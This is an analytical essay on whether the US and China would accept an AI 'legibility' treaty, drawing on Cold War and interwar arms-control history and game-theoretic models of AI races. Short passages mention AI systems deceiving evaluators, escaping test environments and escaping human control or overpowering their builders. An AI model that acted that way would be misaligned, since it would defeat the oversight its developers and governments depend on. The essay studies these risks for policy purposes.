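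Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that by 1970 American MIRVs were ready for deployment and the Soviet Union had not started testing its own (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, 2009). A ban then would have worked like a cap, because it would have forbidden a design that only the leader had.

During the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), but on terms the other rejected. The American proposal banned testing and deployment and required on-site inspection. It also included demands that Arms Control Wonk considers more onerous, such as limits on upgrading Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars. The Soviet proposal banned production and deployment but not testing,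 so Soviet engineers could have continued developing MIRVs. American satellites could not have seen how many warheads a deployed missile carried.

Dobrynin believed that the Americans had demanded inspections because they knew Moscow would refuse. He recalled Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, teasing him about the Soviet wish to ban "something you don't have and we already do". Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the American offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". A leader can avoid a treaty this way without openly refusing one. If a future leader demanded AI inspections that its rival was certain to reject, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the demand was sincere.

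The SALT I agreement of May 1972 left MIRVs unrestricted. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054, and 740 submarine-launched missiles to America's 656. The United States still had more warheads because of MIRVs. In a letter cited by Kieninger, Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, put the totals at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. Kissinger told the Senate that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

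The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) predicted that critics of the agreement would object that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in numbers.

The United States, then the leader, kept MIRVs, a technology that later made its own forces more vulnerable. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its intercontinental missiles, many of which could carry heavier loads than American ones. According to an official Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

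On 3 December 1974, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970". Five years later, he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs.

Refusing a ban may have been rational in 1970, despite his regret. The Soviet Union was deploying 200 to 300 new missiles a year, and Kissinger saw MIRVs as a crucial counterweight. The United States could not have relied on a ban it had no means of checking. American officials may also have expected their lead to last longer than it did. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose director favoured a ban, predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on its large SS-9 missiles by 1978.

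But officials had been warned about the consequences of refusing. Gerard Smith, the agency's director, argued in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". In July 1970 Kissinger himself warned Nixon that American land-based missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how quickly this would happen.

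The MIRV case is therefore better evidence that a leader will refuse a ban than that refusing serves its interests. A leader would give up less under a legibility tax than under a MIRV ban, since it could keep using AI in a weaker form. The American lead in MIRVs lasted about four years, while the American lead in AI is four to eight months. If a leader refuses a treaty to protect such a short lead, it must expect to extend that lead or to gain something lasting before losing it.

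### What American officials have said about slowing AI

In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson collected statements by American officials who describe AI as a race with China. Soon after taking office in 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order imposing basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies. His administration's AI Action Plan, published later that year, called for less red tape and made "dominance in this global race" its main goal. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused AI development to work on safety, people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the United States should beat China through innovation and not burden its developers with European-style regulation.

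Most of these statements are objections to restrictions that would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. A government could reject such restrictions for that reason and still accept a limit that applied to both countries. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, warned that if America fell behind China in AI, it would fall behind everywhere. But a proportional tax that both sides obeyed might not change which country was ahead, so his warning does not show whether he would oppose one.

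The goal of dominance conflicts with a cap that would let China draw level, though not necessarily with a tax that preserved the American lead. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth went further when he ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into various military systems. He said that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want). An official with that view would probably object to giving up military capability for legibility, even if China gave up the same share.

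Hegseth was describing a race without agreed limits, and a reciprocal treaty would change how much the United States risked by slowing down. Public statements may also understate a government's interest in a deal. Weisiger (2024) notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that officials who seem too eager for arms control may encourage a rival to demand political concessions in return. A leader that would accept a legibility tax on good terms therefore has a reason to sound reluctant before negotiations begin.

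## The case that the laggard loses more and will refuse or cheat

A legibility treaty could hurt a laggard more than a leader. The laggard has less computing power to spare for legibility, and a treaty that slowed both sides could keep it in second place. It does have less capability to give up, and it could learn something from inspecting its rival's systems. But if it would see its rival's victory as a disaster, it may prefer to gamble on an unsafe system, even if it has signed the treaty.

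### Paying for legibility with fewer chips

Part of the cost of legible AI may work as a fixed tax, because each side would need tools for interpreting its systems, people who could use them and secure places for inspectors to work. If this overhead takes an amount F out of each side's computing budget, the ratio of leader to laggard rises from A/B to:

(A − F) / (B − F)

The ratio grows without limit as F approaches B, the laggard's whole budget. Suppose the leader has 3.2 units of computing power and the laggard has one. An overhead of 0.2 units raises the leader's advantage to 3.75 to one, and an overhead of 0.5 raises it to 5.4 to one. The effect shrinks if budgets grow and the overhead doesn't. If both budgets grow tenfold, an overhead of 0.5 leaves the ratio at 3.3 to one, close to the original 3.2. A fixed overhead is therefore a serious objection mainly for a laggard that expects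 the next few years to decide the rivalry.

A proportional tax can also become unequal if only one side can replace what it loses. In the earlier example, the leader has 100 units and the laggard has 50. Suppose both give up half, and the leader then buys enough chips to recover half its loss, while export controls stop the laggard from buying any. The leader ends up with 75 units and the laggard with 25, so the leader's advantage grows from 2:1 to 3:1. With the contest function used earlier and m = 2, its chance of prevailing rises from 80% to 90%.

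China is in something like this position. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A few days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A Chinese laboratory that needed twice the computing power to make a legible system competitive would therefore have trouble both buying and renting it.

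Bessent added that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. He was defending the controls, so his estimate of the gap deserves some caution. But if he is right about the orders, China is not buying all the computing power it is allowed to buy, and its shortage comes partly from trying to become independent of American suppliers. Needing extra computing would still burden China more than the United States.

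The argument is weaker if legibility mostly adds costs that grow with use, such as extra computing each time the system runs. The two states could also reduce the fixed costs by sharing their tools.

### Staying second

A treaty that protects a lead, as Killian hoped a test ban would, gives the laggard a reason to refuse. If the laggard expects to close a six-month gap within three years, a treaty that preserves the gap denies it that equality, even if it gives up little capability when it signs. India objected to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on similar grounds.

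The way inspectors enforced a proportional tax might keep the laggard from closing the gap, even though the tax alone would not. If neither country could use a new design until inspectors had approved it, and approval took longer than the research, the speed of inspection would limit both countries' progress. A laggard with faster researchers could not then use them to catch up.

But a laggard that expects to fall further behind has reason to accept a fixed ratio, which protects it from a worse one. Japan accepted a ratio for this reason in 1922.

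### Why Japan signed and why it left

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the United States proposed that Britain, the United States and Japan limit their battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty they signed in February 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy less. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70% of the American total instead of the 60% they got, because they thought 70% was the least that would let them defeat an American fleet after it had crossed the Pacific.

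Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and Japan's chief delegate, accepted the lower figure because he did not think Japan could afford a naval arms race with the United States. The navy was already taking nearly a third of the government's budget, and the American economy was far larger. Without a treaty, the United States could have built a much greater advantage than five to three.

In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet would have had to fight far from a well-equipped base, so Japan's navy was relatively stronger in its own waters than the 60% ratio suggested. American code-breakers were reading Tokyo's cables, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60% if pressed.

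Many Japanese officers never accepted the bargain. Katō Kanji, the delegation's senior naval expert (no relation to the minister), opposed the ratio at the conference and later became chief of the naval general staff. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the limits to smaller warships. It allowed Japan nearly 70% of the American tonnage across those classes, but only 60% in heavy cruisers, which the naval staff cared about most. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi approved the treaty over the naval staff's objections, and his opponents accused him of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died of his wounds the following year.

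By 1934 the treaty's opponents controlled Japan's navy. Japan demanded the same upper limit for all the major naval powers. Britain and the United States refused, and on 29 December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

Japan had other reasons to leave the treaties besides the ratio. Its army had seized Manchuria in 1931, it had announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations, and its armed forces had grown more powerful at home. But the ratio gave opponents of the treaties a simple grievance, because its numbers ranked Japan below two other countries. A legibility tax would be less open about rank than a naval ratio, because it would set a rule for designs without stating where each side stood. But if the rule kept China behind the United States year after year, it might come to look much the same.

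The race that followed supported the minister's original judgement. In July 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the US Navy by about 70%, which Japan could not hope to match. The treaties had restrained the stronger economy more than the weaker one, and Japan gave up that protection to escape the insult. A laggard can therefore lose by refusing an unequal limit. Its leaders will see this only if they expect to lose an open race, and they may change their minds about that long after signing.

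### When a laggard gambles

A laggard that stays in the race must also decide how much danger to accept to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, preliminary draft, November 2022) analyses this decision in a formal model. Research from July 2026 still cites that draft.

Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state at level 3 can use the technology without risk of failure or disaster.

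In each period, both states choose at the same time whether to deploy a version or wait. A state at level 2 can deploy a version of capability 2 or 1, while a state at level 1 can deploy only a version of capability 1. More capable versions are more likely to win the race but are also more dangerous, because the risk of disaster depends on the gap between what a state knows and what it deploys. The risk is highest in a full deployment, when a state deploys the most capable version available to it. It is lower in a cautious deployment, when a state at level 2 deploys a version of capability 1.

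If one state deploys a more capable version than the other, it gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster. The other state gets its chance only if the first does neither. If the versions are equally capable, the order is random. The race continues until one state wins or causes a disaster.

If there is a disaster, both states lose 1. Otherwise, the winner of the race loses nothing and the loser loses e, a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity. An e near 0 means a state hardly minds if its rival wins, and an e near 1 means defeat is almost as bad as the disaster. Their example of low enmity is Britain watching the United States develop a new weapon.

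Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Because the laggard understands the technology less well, it can compete immediately only by deploying fully. If it waits until it reaches level 2, it can deploy the same capability at lower risk. Waiting is attractive if defeat would be tolerable or if its current technology would probably fail anyway. If defeat would be terrible and its technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard deploys immediately despite the risk. The leader may then take more risk too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

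This produces the paper's main finding about rank. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the shared risk falls when the laggard catches up, because it no longer has to gamble. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, catching up raises the risk, because a state that had been waiting begins to deploy. At very low enmity, neither state deploys until it has mastered the technology, so there is no shared risk whether or not the laggard catches up.

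Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the other parameters, a race with a laggard is more dangerous than a race between two equal rivals when the product of two quantities is above a threshold. These are enmity and the chance that a version of capability 1 ends the race, in victory or disaster. Greater enmity can therefore compensate for weaker technology in the laggard's calculation, but a laggard with hopeless technology waits however much it hates its rival.

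China is four to eight months behind the United States, close enough that it seems to fit the model's capable laggard better than its hopeless one. If the two governments are also hostile enough, a treaty that preserved the gap would keep the race in its more dangerous state. The model cannot show whether they are that hostile, because nobody has measured e for either country and a gap of one knowledge level does not correspond to any number of months.

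### Safer technology, riskier race

In the same model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In the paper's low-enmity example (e = 0.3), the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and a cautious deployment has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. As the risk of a full deployment varies, the states' behaviour changes at about 17% and again at about 20%.

| Risk of each full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard draws level | Total risk of disaster |
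|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Full | Full | Full | 17% |
| 18% | Cautious | Waits | Full | 9% |
| 22% | Waits | Waits | Cautious | 4% |

The last column is an illustrative calculation from the paper's parameters. It gives the chance that the race ever ends in disaster if the two states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour that neither has a reason to abandon. A safety improvement that cut the risk of a full deployment from 22% to 16% would roughly quadruple the total risk of disaster, because both states would then think their most capable systems were safe enough to use.

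Once the states deploy everything they have, further improvements reduce the total. But even if the risk of a full deployment fell to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the total would be about 5%, still higher than in the bottom row.

This matters for a legibility treaty because one reason to build systems people can understand is to find faults before they cause harm. If legibility made advanced systems somewhat safer, two moderately hostile states might deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. The improvement is more likely to help between bitter rivals, who may already be deploying their riskiest systems. In the model, lower enmity never increases the minimum risk of disaster, so a treaty that made each side less afraid of the other's victory could also help, even if it had little effect on the technology.

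### What an equal rule would leave the laggard

Stafford and colleagues do not model treaties, but in their framework an equal rule could exclude a laggard. Suppose a treaty allowed each state to deploy only systems one level below its knowledge, on the grounds that no state fully understands the most capable version it can build. A leader at level 2 could still deploy a version of capability 1, but a laggard at level 1 could deploy nothing.

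This fixed tax of one level on both sides takes everything the laggard has. With the parameters of the low-enmity example, and a leader that deployed its permitted version in every period, the laggard would catch up before the race ended only about 13% of the time. A laggard with high enmity would have an obvious reason to refuse such a rule, or to sign it and deploy in secret. The example shows the rule at its harshest, because a real state a few months behind would still have older systems that it understood.

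### Evidence for and against the desperate laggard

*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race for a dangerous military technology in which states trade safety for performance. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically in order to win, so the danger would come instead when the laggard catches up. Legibility inspections would tell each side how far apart the two were, so they could either ease the race or intensify it. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is less risky when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own.

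The two papers partly disagree because they assume a state has different options. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that catches up gains a safer way to compete and can wait for an even safer version. Without those options, a state in a close race has little reason to hold back.

There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people in a race where a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more at once, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

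The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In further analysis, the researchers found that players chose the unsafe option more often after an opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind. The first result was robust. The evidence for an effect of being behind was weaker, because it was statistically significant when the analysis included players' first-round choices (p = 0.048) but not when it excluded them (p = 0.113).

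These players risked only their own winnings, unlike the states in the main version of Stafford and colleagues' model, and a government has advisers and much more to lose. The experiment makes the desperate laggard more plausible but doesn't show that states behave this way. Its stronger result, that players copied each other's recklessness, may matter more for a treaty. If states do the same, a laggard that merely suspects the leader of cheating may start to cheat too.

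### What China has said

Chinese leaders have described AI as something every country has a right to develop. In November 2025, President Xi Jinping told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that AI should benefit the people of all countries and that the region should close its digital and AI divides. In the Chinese text, *習近平峰會講話全文 提出成立世界人工智能合作組織* (習, 2025), he also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, through which countries would cooperate on development strategies, rules and technical standards. A year later, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he called for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in science and technology.

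Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, had used similar words at the United Nations Security Council in September 2025. According to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*, he also opposed protectionism and said that AI must remain under human control. Beijing could cite this language against a treaty that took more from the laggard than from the leader. But the statements are about access to technology, and none of them includes a demand that China have systems as capable as America's.

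A more direct test came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. In the same essay he argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

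The state-run Global Times went further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Many Japanese officers had similarly seen the naval ratio as a rival's attempt to present its own advantage as a contribution to peace.

Guo's reply responded to Amodei's framing of the issue and did not reject every kind of limit. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, argues in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the reply took no position on any particular mechanism for slowing down. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh a safety proposal's competitive consequences as well as its benefits whenever the proposal also tries to preserve an American lead. Beijing might therefore respond differently to the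 same legibility tax if it were proposed without chip controls.

Two weeks after Guo's remarks, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions no limits on AI systems and no means of verifying them. Guo said the dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave November as the date of the next round, and suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

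By then Xi and President Trump had met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes, was broader and less definite. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

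This is some evidence that China will discuss a restriction applying equally to both sides. But the restriction would reduce China's capability only slightly, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition over AI. In the same week, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

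China's domestic rules are a better guide to its position on verification than its diplomacy is. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. In non-binding guidance, a national standards committee has also warned of models deceiving evaluators and escaping from test environments, and asked developers to check safety during training. But Zhao notes that the rules give no independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory while it develops a model. A legibility treaty might require China to give US inspectors that kind of access, which it has not yet given independent evaluators at home.

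## The case that shared danger matters more than rank

Leaders and laggards that refuse a legibility tax fear losing ground to a rival. That fear matters less if the systems they are racing to build could escape human control, because that would ruin both states, whichever was ahead. A state that believed this might accept the tax even if it lost some standing, provided legible systems were safer. Several formal models of AI races estimate how great the danger would have to be, though their results differ on whether a leader would ever slow down alone.

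### Spending a lead on safety

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity, much as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

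Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when:

s = Δ/e

The leader can take precautions up to this level without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it uses its whole lead for safety but goes no further. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster.

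In this example, an enforced rule that made both teams take full precautions would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.3 to 0.5. The leader would still win. But at maximum enmity the laggard would gain nothing, because it would regard defeat as no better than disaster.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) show in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that sharing the winnings has the same effect as reducing enmity. If the winner must give half its gains to causes that every team values as highly as its own victory, enmity halves, and a leader can choose total safety with half the lead it would otherwise need.

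Legibility inspections would also tell each side how far along the other was, which Armstrong and colleagues think could be dangerous. By their formulas, two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2 face no risk of disaster if neither knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything. At low enmity, the risk can be lower when both know everything than when each knows only its own capability, which is closer to what Emery-Xu and colleagues found. The hazard arises because teams adjust their precautions to what they learn. A treaty that fixed and enforced their precautions would remove that choice.

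### When winning is dangerous too

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to win a race to superintelligence. These people assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, even the winner would be in great danger.

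A state that expected a rival to gain such an advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project was finished. It might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare much time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws on this argument and adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

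Even without a war, the winner might lose control of its AI. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve so fast that no rival can catch up, which leaves little time to work out how to control it. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. If the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could still overpower their own government, so an American victory might end American democracy.

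Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if its rival does, and races only because it expects its rival to race. In their numerical example, restraint by both states is worth 10 to each, and a race is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state that held back gets 0. (This requires reading the second state's payoff first in each cell of their table. In the usual order, a state would do best to hold back whatever its rival did.)

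With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has at least a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible. But the result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone and winning. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back, and if it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

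In another example, a state concerned only with survival still races. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement could change this decision only if it cut the 20% chance to below 10%.

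Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, challenge the assumption that the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, states have less reason to race. But a laggard also has less reason to start a war to stop the leader, which removes part of the case for restraint.

The argument supports some legibility treaties better than others. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because inspectors could hardly tell military systems from civilian ones and both states will use AI throughout their economies. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would need conspicuous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. By this reasoning, a legibility tax on the most advanced projects is more likely to succeed than one on every AI system.

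### Weighing the prize against the danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, analyses when a race is a prisoner's dilemma. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

Two identical countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as losing control. By accelerating alone, a country therefore gains:

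(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If this is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is negative, restraint by both is stable because neither has a reason to accelerate first. For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, restraint is stable when c is more than 18. But mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is. Once one country accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does, so a country that holds back alone reduces its chance of winning without becoming safer.

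Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and both countries earn something from the AI they already have. Restraint is then stable if:

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R

R is what a country earns in a round by showing restraint, minus what it would earn by accelerating alone. A legibility tax would probably make R negative, because less capable systems would earn less. If the tax took away one unit per round and p was 0.9, c would have to exceed 27 instead of 18 in the example above. If p was 0.5, c would only have to exceed 19. Two states that think AGI is far away will therefore find it harder to accept what they lose to legibility each round.

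*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, reaches the compatible conclusion that adding cumulative existential risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation. But Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical, so their model cannot show whether a leader or a laggard would be more willing to hold back.

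### A model with a leader and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, addresses that question. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses takes full precautions and so develops AI more slowly, but it can still win. A pause in this model is therefore closer to a legibility tax than to a ban. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, and each state loses C in a catastrophe.

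| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap between leader and laggard | 0, 0.1 or 0.2 |
| σ | Uncertainty about who will win, given the gap | 0.1 |
| W | Winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all) | 1 |
| C | Cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win | Varies |
| s | Safety level, or the chance that the winner avoids catastrophe | 1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races |
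| B | Boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ | 1.5 |

The 15% risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In a survey of more than 2,700 of them, between 38% and 51% gave disasters on this scale at least a 10% chance. Median estimates for human extinction alone are often around 5%.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

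A state will pause beside a rival that also pauses if C is at least:

W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

It will pause even if its rival races when C is at least:

sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P and the laggard with probability 1 − P. A state that will probably lose has more to gain by racing, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will pause.

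With a gap of 0.1, P is 0.731. The first part of the first formula, W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)), comes to 5.18. Multiplying this by 0.269 and subtracting 1 gives 0.39 for the leader. The same calculation with 0.731 gives 2.79 for the laggard. The other figures in the table follow the same way.

| Gap | Leader pauses beside a pausing laggard | Laggard pauses beside a pausing leader | Leader pauses against a racing laggard | Laggard pauses against a racing leader |
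|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 13.42 |
| 0.2 | Below 0 | 3.56 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, each state would pause if it were confident that the other would, but a mutual race is also stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Preemption, both race.

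Suppose C is 2, so that losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. With a gap of 0.1, the laggard races whatever the leader does, and the leader races too. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard still races, but the leader pauses. Full precautions set a state back as much as losing 0.15 of capability would. A leader ahead by only 0.1 would therefore fall behind if it paused alone, and its chance of winning would drop from 73% to 38%. A leader ahead by 0.2 would stay in front, though its chance would drop from 88% to 62%. In return, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 15% to about 6%, because the reckless laggard would win less than half the time.

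This supports the earlier argument that a leader has slack, since a sufficiently frightened leader will give up some of its lead for safety even without a treaty. But a small lead can be worse than none. At a C of 2, two equal states are in the world of Trust and could both pause, while a gap between about 0.03 and 0.17 makes both race.

### Who would want a treaty

These thresholds show when a state would keep to an unenforced pause, but not whether it would want an enforced one. Under the paper's payoffs, both states always do better if both pause than if both race, because the equal penalty removes the risk of catastrophe without changing either state's chance of winning. With a C of 2 and a gap of 0.1, an enforced treaty would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.32 to 0.73 and the laggard's from −0.07 to 0.27.

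With a gap of 0.2, the leader would pause even without the treaty. The treaty would raise its payoff from 0.51 to 0.88 but cut the laggard's from 0.21 to 0.12, because the laggard would lose the benefit of racing against a cautious rival. So the laggard would refuse to sign. The leader could not credibly threaten to race, since racing would give it only 0.45, less than the 0.51 it gets by pausing alone. A leader known to fear catastrophe may therefore have to offer the laggard something more than its own restraint.

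These results are sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured. With a gap of 0.1 and a C of 2, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 changes the mutual race to Trust. Doubling σ to 0.2 has a larger effect and makes both states pause. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how loosely capability determines the winner.

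In Abraham and colleagues' model, the leader would never pause alone, because both countries suffer the shared harm as soon as either accelerates. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on who wins, so a cautious leader protects both states by finishing first. Roussel and colleagues' assumption seems better for loss of control, where the danger comes from the system that a state builds. Abraham and colleagues' assumption makes more sense for the risk of war, because a race could cause a war before anyone wins.

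### When the tax and the danger don't match

Roussel and colleagues use one number, s, for both the risk a state takes by racing and the capability it gains, so a 15% risk of catastrophe comes with a gain equivalent to 0.15 in capability. Under a legibility tax, the capability a state gives up need not match the risk it removes. A state could give up a lot of capability and remove little danger, for example if inspectors could follow a system's reasoning but nobody fixed the faults they found. Or a design change that sacrifices little capability could expose the most dangerous faults.

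An illustrative version of the model, again with a gap of 0.1, separates the two quantities. If legibility lowers capability by 0.15 but cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 10%, the laggard complies without enforcement only when C is at least 9.2, instead of 2.8. If legibility removes the whole risk and lowers capability by only 0.05, a C of 0.9 is enough. So shared danger is a good reason to accept a legibility tax only to the extent that the tax reduces the danger. A government could be terrified of losing control of AI and still reject a treaty because it doubted that inspection would help.

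The model also gives both states the same C, and Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that both countries see the risks the same way. In practice, one government may take the danger much more seriously than its rival. In that case, the laggard's fear matters more than the leader's. With a gap of 0.1, a leader with a C of 0.5 and a laggard with a C of 3 would both keep to a pause. If those values were swapped, the laggard would cheat.

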